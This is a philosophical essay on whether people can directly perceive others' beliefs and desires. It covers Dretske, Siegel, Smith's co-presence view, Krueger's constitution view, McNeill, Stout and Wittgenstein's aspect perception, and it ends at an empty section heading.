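# Can We See What Other People Believe and Want? Direct Perception, Aspect Perception and Their Limits

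## What would it mean to see that someone believes or wants something?

In the philosophy of mind, *direct perception* is the view that people can perceive some of one another's mental states without having to work them out from behaviour. Most of the debate has concerned emotions, such as anger in a face or sadness in slumped shoulders. Beliefs and desires have had less attention, although people constantly rely on them to explain and predict what others do. For example, if Ana opens the fridge and reaches for a bottle, an onlooker might say he can see that she wants a beer. Krueger (2018), in *Direct Social Perception*, uses almost the same scene to illustrate the view that the desire is present in the reaching, so whoever sees the reaching sees the desire. The onlooker's remark is an ordinary one, but philosophers dispute whether it is literally true or a loose way of reporting a conclusion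 he drew too fast to notice.

### Attitudes and their contents

Believing and wanting are *propositional attitudes*, states of mind whose object can be stated in a "that" clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the stock examples of believing that the earth moves and hoping that it will rain. What follows the "that" is the *content* of the attitude. Attitude and content vary independently, so Ana can believe, hope or doubt the same thing, that there is beer in the fridge. "She wants a beer" has no "that" clause, but we can easily supply one, since what she wants is that she have a beer. Beliefs and desires also differ in how they relate to the world. If the fridge turns out to be empty, Ana's belief that there is beer in it was false and she ought to drop it. Her desire for a beer was unsatisfied rather than false, and the fridge would have to change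 to satisfy it.

So the onlooker has claimed both that Ana wants something and that what she wants is a beer. The second claim is the problem. Anger and disgust have characteristic facial expressions, but believing that there is beer in the fridge does not. Spaulding, in *On Direct Social Perception*, describes the lowered brows, pressed lips and bulging eyes of anger and the wrinkled nose of disgust, and notes that most people can recognise such emotions from a still picture.

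Emotions often have contents too, so it would be too quick to conclude that emotions are visible and attitudes are not. A passer-by can see that a man at a bus stop is furious without knowing what he is furious about. The same is true of doubt, which everyone counts as a propositional attitude. The philosopher Susanna Siegel imagines a traveller who gradually learns to recognise an unfamiliar facial expression as one of doubt. Westfall discusses the case in *Other Minds Are Neither Seen Nor Inferred* and observes that noticing someone's doubt tends to raise the question of what the person is doubtful of. A face may reveal the attitude but much less about its content.

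A further problem with beliefs is that no particular behaviour goes with them. In Spaulding's example, she believes that a colleague is mildly allergic to peanuts. The belief might lead her to skip her usual peanut butter sandwich when they meet for lunch or, if she would rather not talk to him, to leave the open jar on her desk. What she does depends on what she wants. Similarly, Ana's desire leads to this particular reach only because of what she believes about the bottle. If she thinks it is ginger ale, the same arm movement expresses a desire for ginger ale. To tell from someone's behaviour what they believe, an observer therefore seems to need to know already what they want, and vice versa.

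One recent proposal puts the limit of perception at this point. *Direct Social Perception and the Two-Systems Theory of Mindreading* (2026) starts from Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill's theory of *mindreading*, the psychologists' term for attributing mental states to others by whatever process. On their theory, people have a fast, automatic system that tracks simple relations, such as what someone has come across, and a slower, more flexible one that handles full beliefs and desires. The paper proposes that the fast system lets the onlooker perceive Ana as alive, attentive and acting with some purpose, while the thought that she wants a beer comes from the slower system and involves inference. This would explain why other people seem both open to view and hard to know. But the proposal is an attempt to fit existing theories together, and it would take separate arguments and experiments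 to establish whether perception really stops short of content.

### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

The verb "see" has two senses, and the philosopher Fred Dretske did most to separate them. A diver can see a cuttlefish without having any idea what it is, as long as the animal stands out visually from its surroundings. If it happens to be the oldest cuttlefish on the reef, then the diver has seen the oldest cuttlefish on the reef. To see *that* it is a cuttlefish, the diver must also have the concept of a cuttlefish and apply it to the animal. Spaulding makes the same point with an insect, which can see a tennis ball but cannot see that it is one.

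The distinction separates the claim that the onlooker sees Ana's desire, as he sees the bottle, from the claim that he sees that she wants a beer. The two claims are independent. Dain (2017) reports in *Remarks on Perception and Other Minds* that Dretske thought we can see that someone is angry but denied that we see the anger. Someone who took the same view of Ana's desire could accept the onlooker's whole remark and still hold that her desire is invisible.

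Spaulding argues that a defender of direct perception should care about seeing that someone has a mental state, not merely seeing the state itself. Seeing Ana's desire without recognising it as a desire would not help the onlooker to understand what she is doing. Overgaard (2017) reaches a similar verdict in *The Unobservability Thesis*, using a thought experiment of Dretske's. In it, Martians look exactly like human beings and can make themselves invisible, but they become strongly magnetic when they do. A visible Martian is easy to see but very hard to identify. When a Martian is invisible, cutlery and paperclips cling to it in the outline of a walking figure, and Overgaard suggests that with enough practice people might come to identify such figures as Martians by vision alone, much as they identify dogs. Similarly, nobody sees moving air, but anyone can see from the branches that it is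 windy. We can therefore infer little from whether a thing is itself visible about how much thinking it takes to identify it.

This is convincing as far as it goes, but it still matters whether the onlooker sees the desire itself. Someone who notices newspapers piling up on the neighbours' step can see that they are away, but this is plainly a conclusion from evidence. If the onlooker sees that Ana wants a beer only in this way, defenders of direct perception have gained nothing. They need to say what he sees that makes his case different, and the obvious candidate is her desire, or at least part of it.

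### Hidden or in plain view

The view opposed to direct perception, the *unobservability claim*, holds that other people's mental states are hidden from the senses and so have to be inferred. The psychologist Alan Leslie wrote in 1987 that the mental states of others are "completely hidden from the senses" and "can only ever be inferred". Overgaard points out that the word "completely" excludes even the modest suggestion that a mental state might have several parts, some hidden and others, like a scowl, visible. Few writers argue for the claim at length, and Dain finds that many do not argue for it at all. Meyer and Baggs (2025), in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, describe it as the assumption that still dominates the debate.

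Gomes (2017), in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, traces the dispute over whether we perceive or infer other minds back to Thomas Reid and John Stuart Mill. Reid wrote in 1785 that we know other minds through a natural kind of perception. Mill replied in 1865 that we know them through the same sort of reasoning that took Newton from falling apples to the orbits of planets. He argued by analogy that other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings, so they probably have feelings too. Max Scheler, a German philosopher writing in the 1910s, thought this misdescribed the experience. He held that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with a person's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blush, and he advised anyone whose theory of perception ruled this out to look again at the facts. In 1918 the philosopher Nathalie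 Duddington used child development to attack Mill's argument. A two-year-old understands "mother is angry", and Duddington thought it absurd to suppose that the child had first studied its own angry voice and cross face and then noticed the resemblance. Maurice Merleau-Ponty later wrote that we perceive another person's grief or anger in their conduct, without first consulting our own inner experience, and Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we describe a face as sad or bored even when we can't describe its features in any other way.

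Wittgenstein is an awkward ally for the others. *Wittgenstein, mindreading and perception* argues that although Wittgenstein says that we see emotions, he denies that this is a claim about any process by which we come to know of them. His question was what we mean by "perception" when we talk this way. (His remarks on seeing one thing *as* another, as when a drawing looks now like a duck and now like a rabbit, bear on the matter as well.)

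Nearly all these authors' examples are feelings. Scheler also lists an entreaty in outstretched hands and the tenor of someone's thoughts in the sound of the words, but the tenor of a thought is much less than its content. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* (2025) notes that Duddington's 1918 paper distinguishes recognising that another mind is present from discerning what that mind thinks or feels. Duddington thought that we often manage only the former. We perceive that the people we pass in the street are living beings and hardly anything more. Perceiving a mind does not reveal all its thoughts and wishes, any more than perceiving a table reveals its atoms. The tradition therefore gives much more support to the claim that an onlooker can see Ana's eagerness than to the claim that he sees that she wants a beer.

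### Experience, process and justification

The dispute has lasted partly because "Can we see what someone believes or wants?" may be a question about what the onlooker's visual experience contains, how the onlooker reached a judgement, or what justifies that judgement. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Overgaard suggests working out the contents of an experience by asking when it would be inaccurate. An experience as of something red and round is accurate only if the thing is red and round. Now suppose the onlooker thinks Ana wants a beer, but she can't stand beer and is fetching the bottle for her brother. If her wanting a beer was part of how she looked to him, he had something like an illusion. If his experience took in only her arm, the fridge and the bottle, it was accurate, and he then misjudged what she was up to.

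The process is a matter for psychology, and introspection is a poor guide to it. Spaulding notes that seeing a coffee cup takes a lot of unconscious computation, as the visual system picks out edges and surfaces and builds a three-dimensional representation. Yet nobody concludes from this that we infer that the cup is there. So complicated processing does not show that the onlooker inferred Ana's desire. He could still have inferred it without being aware of any reasoning, since many psychologists believe that some inferences are fast, automatic and unconscious. Much depends on what counts as an inference, and the two sides tend to use the word differently.

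Justification concerns what the onlooker's judgement rests on. He may be entitled to it only because he is also entitled to believe that the bottles in the fridge door are beer, that Ana drinks beer, and that no guest in the next room is waiting for one. Or the look of the scene may be enough. Gomes warns against confusing this question with the worry that Ana might be pretending. The problem specific to minds is to explain how the onlooker knows what Ana believes or wants. The mere possibility of error is not specific to minds, since the onlooker might also be hallucinating the fridge.

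Westfall holds that visual experience never presents mental states, yet often justifies judgements about them immediately, without support from other beliefs. Westfall motivates the separation of experience from judgement with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows the trick judges that the lines are equal, though they still look unequal. Whether or not Westfall is right about minds, the position is coherent. That is enough to block a very common argument, which starts from the feeling that we just see what people want, infers that we make no inference, and concludes that the judgement needs no further support. How the experience feels, how we form the judgement and what justifies it are separate questions.

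### Attitudes that show and attitudes that do not

The example so far has been an easy one for the onlooker, because Ana is acting on her desire. People are not acting on most of what they believe and want at any given moment. An attitude is *expressive*, in the sense used here, when it shows in what the person is now doing, saying or looking like, and *detached* when the person holds it but it does not show in any of these ways. Ana's desire for a beer is expressive as she reaches for the bottle. At the same moment she believes that the corner shop shuts at ten, and this belief is detached. The onlooker may know that she believes this, perhaps because she mentioned it yesterday, but he does not know it from watching her at the fridge.

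The distinction is descriptive and leaves open whether anyone perceives expressive attitudes. An attitude can be expressive at one time and not at another. Ten minutes earlier, Ana may have wanted the same beer during a phone call without showing it.

Philosophers already draw a related distinction. They call an attitude *occurrent* when it is active, for instance in guiding what someone does, and *standing* when the person has it but it is inactive, like the desire to propose to one's partner in the months before one acts on it. Spaulding draws a similar distinction among emotions and argues that only occurrent ones, such as a flash of anger, can plausibly be perceived. To judge that Dan is jealous by disposition, one has to consider how he would behave in other situations, which no one can do at a glance. But an occurrent attitude can still be detached, as Ana's desire was during the phone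 call, even though she felt it vividly.

It is harder to say whether we can see Ana's belief that there is beer in the fridge. The belief certainly guides her action, since she probably would not have opened the door without it. But she might have opened the door in the same way if she had only hoped to find a beer there, or had gone to check. A belief can guide an action without being visible in it, and it is not obvious what more would have to be true of Ana's movements for us to see this one.

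## How could a state of mind be visible in what someone does?

Anyone who says that we see Ana's desire in her reaching needs to explain how a desire can be visible. Philosophers have offered several explanations, nearly all developed for emotions. Some are based on what visual experience is like, and others on what emotions are.

### Learning to see doubt

Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience* (2010), argues that we are visually conscious of much more than colours and shapes. Things can also look to have complex properties, she argues, even the property of being John Malkovich. To limit her reliance on introspection, she compares pairs of experiences that feel different and asks what would best explain the difference. The traveller who learns to recognise doubt has such a pair of experiences. At first the traveller sees a certain arrangement of brows and mouth, and later the same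 arrangement looks doubtful.

The conclusion that the traveller now sees doubt requires three more steps. First, the difference between the experiences must be visual. Second, it must concern how the face appears to be, not just how sharply or easily the traveller sees it. Third, what the later experience adds must be doubt itself, on the grounds that the colours and shapes have stayed the same.

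Critics have an answer at each step. There is some evidence that people recognise emotions partly by feeling them, so the traveller may now feel a twinge of doubt, or less bewilderment, at a face that looks just as it did before. Or the traveller may see the same things but attend more to the brows and less to everything else. Or the face may look different, but only in shape, because the traveller has learned to pick out a configuration they used to miss. Siegel thinks this last explanation is implausible for facial expressions. Jeff Speaks, in course notes called *Which properties can be part of the content of experience?*, doubts that faces settle the matter and prefers the example of reading. We can imagine someone examining every letter on a page before they can understand any of it, so that no unnoticed shapes are left to discover.

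But if understanding a written word adds its meaning to what we see, we can see almost anything, because words can mean almost anything. Extending the argument to beliefs raises the same problem, because people can believe almost anything too.

The reply from attention also depends on what counts as perceivable. Calzavarini and Voltolini (2022), in *Perception of Faces and Other Progressively Higher-Order Properties*, count a property as perceivable if and only if we grasp it immediately, without choosing to, and through a holistic form of attention. By that standard, a change in how the traveller attends to the face could be a sign that the traveller perceives something new, and not a rival explanation. This only helps someone who accepts the standard, and philosophers still disagree about what the standard should be. Voltolini (2026), in *The N&S Conditions for a Higher-level Property to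 Be Perceivable*, denies that brain activity can decide the matter. He argues, against Tyler Burge, that a property may be perceivable even if grasping it doesn't produce a specific activation in the brain's perceptual areas. Comparing experiences therefore gives Siegel's conclusion some support but doesn't establish it. Experiments on perceptual adaptation, in which looking at one thing for a while changes how the next thing looks, may provide stronger support.

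### The hidden side of a frown

Joel Smith (2010), in *Seeing Other People*, starts from the fact that he can tell, apparently just by looking, that his baby daughter is miserable. To explain how, he borrows an observation from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. When we look at a book, only its front reflects light into our eyes, yet we experience a solid thing with a back and insides. Husserl says the back is *co-presented* in the experience. Smith argues that this is more than a belief that the book has a back. In a room full of trompe l'oeil paintings, made to look like windows onto a landscape, a visitor who knows they are flat will still see trees and houses that look solid.

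For Husserl, co-presentation consists in anticipation. To see the book as having a back is partly to be ready for how it will look if one walks round it. Smith suggests that another person's misery is co-presented in a similar way when we see their frown. Husserl had already noticed that we can't walk round a frown to see the misery, as we can walk round a book to see its back. He proposed that we instead anticipate more behaviour. If someone's frown co-presents misery, we are ready for behaviour that fits misery, such as signs of self-pity, and if it never comes, our experience stops being coherent.

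Smith combines this with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to. Suppose, to simplify, that being in state M consists in being such that one will behave in way B if event I happens. An observer who perceptually anticipates B if I happens has anticipations that match the role of M, and Smith proposes that this observer thereby perceives the person as being in M. For example, the father who sees his daughter as miserable might perceptually anticipate that she will quieten if someone picks her up and wail if they put her down again. His anticipations will never match everything that misery involves, so he may see that she is miserable without seeing whether her misery is abject or tolerable.

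Krueger objects that on this view we still see only behaviour, such as an angry man's flushed cheeks and shaking fists. However well our anticipations of his anger turn out, Krueger argues, the claim that mental states are unobservable still stands. Smith replies that a mental state is not *merely* co-presented, as the back of the book is, because the behaviour that manifests it is presented and only the rest is co-presented. But this works only if the behaviour is part of the anger in something like the way the front cover is part of the book. If the flushed cheeks are just an effect of the anger, then seeing them and anticipating more of the same is like seeing smoke and expecting to feel heat.

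Roelofs (2017), in *Seeing the Invisible*, accepts that something stays hidden and treats this as a merit of the co-presence view. We see the back of a book as something out of sight, and Roelofs thinks we similarly perceive other people's minds as private. Cases of good acting suggest that we do perceive them. Suppose a colleague pretends to be delighted by news that you know has made her furious. She may go on looking happy to you however often you remind yourself that it is an act, which would be odd if you had only inferred her apparent happiness. Yet Roelofs denies that co-presence replaces inference. Other people's mental states figure in our experience through a process that is both perceptual and inferential, and the resulting beliefs are justified only conditionally, as the conclusions of inferences are. This is probably the most defensible version of the co-presence view. It agrees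 with defenders of direct perception about experience and mostly with Mill about justification.

### Behaviour as part of the state

Krueger and Overgaard's alternative closes the gap by treating expressive behaviour as part of some mental states. On this constitution view, an emotion has inner parts, such as feelings and brain processes, and outer parts, such as a scowl. Someone who sees the scowl therefore sees part of the anger, just as someone who sees the tip of an iceberg sees part of the iceberg.

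Pierre Jacob, a critic of direct perception, has posed a dilemma for this view. Either the scowl constitutes the anger, in which case anger is just behaviour, or it doesn't, in which case we see only the scowl. Krueger reasonably replies that "constitutes" can mean "is a part of" rather than "is the whole of", so the view isn't behaviourism. But then we need some reason to think that scowls are parts of anger and not just effects of it.

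Krueger's evidence comes from people who have lost the ability to express emotions or never had it. Moebius syndrome paralyses both sides of the face from birth. One man with the condition reported that he would "sort of think happy or think sad" without really feeling either. A woman said that she had no emotions as a child and acquired them by copying the expressive people she saw on holiday in Spain. People who have never been able to smile may be poor judges of what is missing, so cases of later paralysis strengthen Krueger's argument. A man with Bell's palsy described being in an "emotional limbo" that lifted over several months as his face began to move again. Krueger also cites similar effects from Botox, which inhibits facial expressions, and reports of weaker fear, anger and sexual arousal after severe spinal injuries. He compares expression to spark plugs, without which an engine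 can't drive a car.

The evidence doesn't support so strong a comparison. A severe spinal injury also cuts off much of what a person feels from the rest of the body, so we can't infer from such cases whether what was missing was anything an onlooker could have seen. And larger experiments on facial feedback, the influence of facial movements on feelings, have found much smaller effects than the clinical reports suggest. In a 1988 study, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces the face into something like a smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it between their lips. In 2016 seventeen laboratories, in a project led by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, repeated the experiment and found practically no difference. A later project led by Nicholas Coles, published in 2022, tested almost 3,900 people in 19 countries. People who copied a smile, or moved their faces into one, reported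 feeling somewhat happier, but the results for the pen were inconclusive. So our faces do seem to affect how we feel, though modestly, but something could have that effect without being part of the feeling. The same is true if expressions "amplify" emotions, as Krueger himself often says, since a loudspeaker amplifies a singer's voice without being part of it.

People can also have emotions and sensations without expressing them. Ken Aizawa points to surgical patients who were paralysed by one drug but not sufficiently anaesthetised by another, and who lay awake in great pain. Krueger replies that if behaviour is only one part of a state, we should expect the other parts to continue without it. This reply is fair, but it makes the next objection harder to answer.

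William McNeill thinks that we see mental states, but doubts that having visible parts is what makes them visible. Someone can see some of the trees in a wood without seeing the wood, or a few cards without seeing the pack. Overgaard answers that trees and cards are members of collections, while a scowl is a component of an integrated whole. Krueger illustrates this with his own campus, the University of Exeter. A visitor who has seen its main buildings has seen the university, but one who has seen only a pebble from outside Krueger's office has not. The argument then depends on whether a scowl is more like the main buildings or the pebble, and here Krueger relies on the clinical evidence that emotions fade or vanish without expression. He could instead argue that expressions are central to emotions because of their effects on other people, whatever they do to the person's own feelings. That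 argument seems promising, but reports of diminished feeling would not support it.

### McNeill's convincing and unconvincing smiles

McNeill, in *Expressions, Looks and Others' Minds*, takes a bolder position, which he calls the Simple Perceptual Hypothesis. On this view, we sometimes see a person's anger, just as we see the redness of a book, and so come to know that they are angry. He points out that a state of mind is a feature of a person and not a separate object, so it doesn't have to reflect light or stand out from a background to be visible. Philosophers have no agreed way of telling which features are perceptible.

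Few philosophers hold this view, and McNeill explains why it sounds wrong. We naturally talk of seeing anger *in* someone's face, but nobody talks of seeing a chair in its front surface. Perseus survived because seeing Medusa in his polished shield was not the same as seeing Medusa. Our way of talking suggests that we know about the anger through our awareness of the expression.

McNeill argues against this with three imaginary women. Sylvia is beaming, and you can tell by looking that she is happy. Jane is smiling and laughing too, but you can somehow tell that she is disappointed. Genevieve isn't smiling at all, yet she strikes you as very happy. If Sylvia's look is how you know she is happy, it must be a look that happy people tend to share. If we describe it broadly, as a smile with bright eyes, then Jane has it and Genevieve doesn't, so judging by it would make you wrong about both.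 We could describe Sylvia's look in enough detail to exclude Jane's, but that would exclude most other happy people too. The remaining option is to say that Sylvia and Genevieve share a "happy look" that has no particular pattern of shapes and colours. But then we can only identify the look by reference to happiness, so it no longer explains how we recognise happiness.

One could respond that we know about Jane and Genevieve from context, or that we don't know in those cases. McNeill replies that the same difficulty arises for fruit. People recognise a lumpy, brown-patched apple at a glance, usually without any special background information, although it looks as much like a mouldy potato as like a supermarket apple. He also points out that nothing stands between us and an apple's colour in the way that an expression supposedly stands between us and anger, because the apple's red look is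 its redness. If no look explains how we recognise apples or anger, perhaps our awareness of them is more like our awareness of colour than we thought.

This is a good argument against the idea that we consult an expression and then move on to the emotion, but a weaker one for the claim that we see the emotion. McNeill grants that behaviour is a link in the causal chain between someone's anger and our awareness of it. We may respond to hundreds of small cues in Jane's face that no usefully short description could capture, and an unconscious inference from those cues would feel just like his examples. Colour is also a special case by his own test. Two objects that no amount of looking could tell apart must be the same colour, but one may be an apple and the other a wax copy. Similarly, an angry man and a perfect actor might look exactly alike. All three examples also assume that we are right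 about these women, which is an empirical matter.

### Expressions as things that happen

Stout, in *Seeing the anger in someone's face*, thinks the debate has gone wrong by treating an expression as a pattern that a photograph can capture. People can match photographed faces to emotions fairly well, whether the emotion was real or faked. They are recognising an angry face, which an actor can produce without being angry. But an actor who isn't angry can only pretend to scowl angrily, since nobody can do anything angrily without anger.

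Stout compares this with a signature. Nothing visible in the ink on a document guarantees that the signature isn't forged. But a witness watches the signing itself, which involves the person whose name it is. Likewise, Stout suggests, we can't see anger in the configuration of a face but may see it in the process of the face contracting into a scowl.

Stout also objects to views on which we see an emotion by seeing part of it. The philosopher Mitchell Green holds that we see someone's anger by seeing its "facial signature", much as we see an apple by seeing one side of it. Stout replies that if that facial pattern could exist without any anger, someone who is aware of the pattern is aware of something less than anger. Adding that conditions are favourable doesn't help. If the observer has to be aware of the conditions, seeing the face is not enough. If not, it is unclear how the conditions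 turn awareness of the pattern into awareness of anger. The constitution view faces the same objection wherever a scowl could occur without anger.

The natural objection to Stout comes from David Hume. On Hume's view, we only ever see a face in one position and then in another, and nothing in the series amounts to anger. Stout answers that processes last through time as objects do, and that we can keep track of them. A process can also realise a disposition. When someone grips your hand, you feel their strength in the grip, and you would learn more about it by arm-wrestling them than by looking at the weights they have lifted. Stout thinks emotions are similar, and that we perceive another person's anger most clearly when we are involved in it, by looking away, answering back or trying to calm them down. He cites Lynne Murray's experiments with two-month-old babies, who interacted happily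 with their mothers over closed-circuit television. When Murray switched to a recording of the mother, the babies became confused, smiled less and looked away more, although she smiled just as often in the recording. The babies were evidently sensitive to whether their mothers were responding to them, but it's less clear that they were perceiving their mothers' feelings.

Even if Hume is wrong about processes, someone can watch an angry scowl without seeing that it is angry. A face can move through exactly the same positions in grief and in mock grief, and Stout's adverbs don't explain what an observer uses to tell them apart.

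García Rodríguez (2021), in *How emotions are perceived*, suspects that thinking of emotions as processes is not much better than thinking of them as icebergs. The tip of an iceberg remains its tip wherever it floats, but what tears express depends on the setting. They may express sorrow at a funeral, joy at an award ceremony, and nothing when hay fever causes them. He proposes that we perceive emotions as *Gestalts*, wholes whose parts get their character from one another and from the setting, as notes do in a melody. If he is right, we perceive the emotion itself without having to reach it through one of its components.

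### Looking for the information

If observers do pick up a pattern extended over a face, a body and some stretch of time, it should be possible to find that pattern. This idea motivates Meyer and Baggs's proposal to rebuild direct perception theory on the work of the psychologist James J. Gibson. Gibson held that our surroundings structure light before it reaches us, and that perceiving is picking up this structure without adding to it by categorising or building mental models. In an example Meyer and Baggs borrow, a cyclist approaches a junction as a car crosses the road ahead. The car blocks the view, but the way its outline shifts leftward in the cyclist's field of view shows that the cyclist will pass safely to its right. On Gibson's approach, the cyclist doesn't have to calculate this.

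For intentions, Meyer and Baggs draw on Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher who denied that an intention is something extra that accompanies an action. On her view, filling a kettle is intentional as part of making tea, and the intention lies in how the steps lead to the goal. If so, an intention might be visible in the order of someone's actions. As evidence, they cite a study by Paul Morris and David Lewis of football players who pretend that an opponent has fouled them. Viewers watched films of falls, some after real collisions and some staged, and mostly judged correctly which were which. The films contained usable clues, since a player who is faking may start to fall too late, roll further than the tackle could have sent him or clutch his face after a blow to the chest.

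These results show that the information was there, as a perceptual theory requires, but not how the viewers used it. Someone who knows football could notice the late fall and very quickly infer that the player was pretending.

The proposal goes back at least to 1983, when McArthur and Baron urged psychologists to identify the stimulus information that reveals qualities such as hostility. More than forty years later, Meyer and Baggs admit that researchers still have to do the difficult work of finding the variables that specify other people's emotions, and that their approach depends on its success. They also recommend that when researchers fail to find a perceptual basis for detecting some social property, they should assume that they haven't looked hard enough. This is sensible advice for a laboratory, but it would be a bad principle for deciding between theories, since no failure could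 ever count against direct perception.

### From anger to a beer

García Rodríguez confines his account to emotions, partly because he isn't sure that beliefs have typical expressions. Desires seem more promising, and Stout's account is the easiest to extend to them. Ana reaches for a beer with an aim, and miming the reach would be a different process, just as pretending to scowl is different from scowling angrily. But she might be fetching the beer for her brother, without wanting to drink one herself. To see her desire to drink, the onlooker would have to see the reach as part of a longer process that ends with Ana drinking, and most of that process hasn't happened yet when he makes his remark.

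The constitution view has more trouble with desires and beliefs than Krueger's beer example might suggest. Ana may have wanted the beer just as much ten minutes earlier, when she was on the phone and there was no reaching to be part of her desire. The Moebius reports, even if we accept them, concern feelings, so Krueger would need comparable evidence that people who cannot act on a desire want the thing less or want it differently. The patients in Aizawa's examples surely wanted the surgeon to stop. Krueger points out that people do sums better when they gesture or use pencil and paper, so the writing may well be part of the calculation. But no action seems to be part of Ana's belief that there is beer in the fridge in this way.

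Smith's account does better with that belief. If Ana believes that there is beer in the fridge, an empty shelf will surprise her. If she only hopes so, it will disappoint her but surprise her less. An onlooker who is ready to see surprise has anticipations that fit belief and not hope. However, the onlooker would expect the same reach and the same surprise if Ana wanted ginger ale and thought the bottles contained it. Smith also concedes that ordinary beliefs can mimic perceptual anticipations. The onlooker's readiness for Ana's surprise may come from knowing that she bought beer yesterday, and a defender of the co-presence view would need a way to tell whether it does.

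McNeill's examples leave out content. You can tell that Jane is disappointed, but not what she is disappointed about. One of Siegel's cases, in *Rich or Thin?* (Siegel and Byrne 2015), is more encouraging. Lift doors open on a stranger, who stiffens as soon as he sees you, clutches his belongings and avoids your eyes. You can tell what he is afraid of because it is you, and because his fear starts when you appear. Ana's case is similar, because the bottle is in plain view and her hand is moving towards it. But applying Siegel's method to the content of Ana's desire would require two experiences of the same reach that differ only in what she seems to want. Comparing an onlooker who takes the bottle for beer with one who takes it for ginger ale wouldn't work, because the bottle itself may look different to them.

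The belief lacks even this advantage while the fridge is shut, because the beer is out of sight. Once the door is open, the onlooker can see the beer and can see that Ana is looking at it, so he can hardly doubt that she believes it is there. But he may have worked out her belief from where the beer is and where she is looking, since anyone in her position would see it.

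## What is aspect perception, and is seeing an expression a case of it?

If the onlooker worked out Ana's belief from where the beer was and where she was looking, it seems he didn't see the belief. But some cases are hard to classify as either seeing or working out. For example, someone may look at a drawing of a duck and suddenly see a rabbit, although the drawing hasn't changed. Wittgenstein often returned to such cases in his later writings, and several philosophers think that seeing sadness in a face is one of them. If they are right, sadness could affect how a face looks even when an artist would have nothing to add to a drawing of it.

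### Two uses of "see"

In the second part of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein starts from two uses of the verb "see". If someone asks what you see, you can answer with a description or a drawing. But you can also say that you see a likeness between two faces, and your listener may see the faces just as clearly without seeing the likeness. He might even draw them accurately, and you might notice in his drawing the likeness he missed. If he had missed a scar, however, his drawing would lack it.

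When you suddenly notice a face's likeness to another, you see that the face hasn't changed, and yet you see it differently. Wittgenstein calls this experience *noticing an aspect*. Philosophers now use *aspect perception* for a wider range of cases in which someone sees or hears a thing as something, such as hearing a bar of music as an introduction.

Noticing an aspect differs from learning a fact by looking. You may know that two cousins look alike, because the whole family says so, and still be unable to see it. You have the concept of a likeness, you see both faces clearly, and you believe the family. So Dretske's distinction between seeing a thing and seeing that something is so doesn't capture what you are missing.

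### A duck, a dog and a likeness

Wittgenstein's most famous example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head that he took from the psychologist Joseph Jastrow. Two long prongs stick out from one side, and you can see them as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. When you switch from seeing one animal to seeing the other, the head seems to face the other way, and so does the dot that serves as its eye, even though you know that the lines haven't changed.

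Neither way of seeing the duck-rabbit is more correct than the other, but that doesn't make every way of seeing it legitimate. Dinishak, in *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception's Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, considers someone who claims to see a skunk. We would want to know which part of the drawing was meant to be which part of the skunk. Context can also favour one aspect of an ambiguous picture. In a textbook, it might help to see a sketch of a man on a hillside as a man sliding down rather than climbing up, but that way of seeing it is "right" only in the sense that it suits the lesson.

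A puzzle picture usually contains something to find. Wittgenstein describes one in which a human shape emerges from what had looked like branches. A better-known example, which Dinishak discusses, looks like a mess of splotches until the viewer sees a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. The splotches stay where they were, but the viewer now sees some as parts of the dog and the rest as background. In the duck-rabbit, one animal replaces another, but here the viewer saw only splotches before seeing the dog. The picture is of a dog, so anyone who sees a map of Greece in it is mistaken. Someone who sees only splotches is missing something. Most people who have seen the dog find it hard to go back to seeing only splotches.

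When you notice a likeness between two faces, neither face changes and no earlier aspect disappears, but you now see them as alike. It is less clear whether you can be wrong about this. Baz (2000), in *What's the Point of Seeing Aspects?*, holds that someone who claims to see a likeness might be lying but couldn't be mistaken. That seems slightly too strong, because on looking again you may decide that you had been thinking of a different person. But facts about anything other than how the faces look won't refute you. Suppose a woman sees her father's chin in her newborn nephew and then learns that the hospital mixed up the babies. She has to give up her belief about where the chin came from, but it still looks like her father's.

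### What the cases have in common

Wittgenstein says that aspect perception includes a great many related phenomena, and he doesn't define it. Still, four features recur often enough to serve as marks of it.

The most important feature of aspect perception is that the aspect can change while the object doesn't. Wittgenstein objects to explaining this as a change in a picture in the viewer's mind. If you drew what you saw before and after the human shape emerged from the branches, you would make the same drawing twice. Saying that the inner picture changed in its organisation, and not in its shapes or colours, doesn't help. A picture that could change in that way would not be much like a picture, so the comparison would explain nothing.

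Aspects are also partly subject to the will. With a little practice you can switch between the duck and the rabbit as you please. A likeness, though, usually strikes you when you aren't looking for one, and trying to see it may not help. Baz argues that what it makes sense to say matters more than how much control we have. It makes sense to ask a friend to look for the likeness, and to give him hints, but not to ask him to see a red ball as green. If people could see colours however they liked, nobody could have learned what "red" and "green" mean.

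Seeing an aspect usually draws on concepts, or at least on something the viewer has learned. Only someone familiar with rabbits can see the duck-rabbit as a rabbit, and seeing a plain triangle as an object that has fallen over also takes imagination. But Wittgenstein also discusses a figure that can look like a white cross on black or a black cross on white, and he thinks a child might react to the change before it could talk. Scotto (2019), in *Meaning is a physiognomy*, distinguishes such optical aspects from conceptual ones but stresses that there is no sharp line between them. Baz, in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, goes further and denies that aspects are concepts, because a concept applies to many things, whereas the look of a particular face can't be separated from that face. Seeing an aspect could still require a concept. Wittgenstein describes a dawning aspect as "half visual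 experience, half thought".

Finally, an aspect relates the thing seen to other things. If someone asks what you saw when you saw the rabbit, copying the drawing won't help, because the copy can also be seen as a duck. You would have to point to other pictures of rabbits, or to real ones. Wittgenstein says that when an aspect dawns, we perceive an "internal relation" between the object and other things, rather than a property of the object like its colour or shape. The relation is internal because you can't describe the rabbit look without relating it to rabbits.

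### Do we always see people under an aspect?

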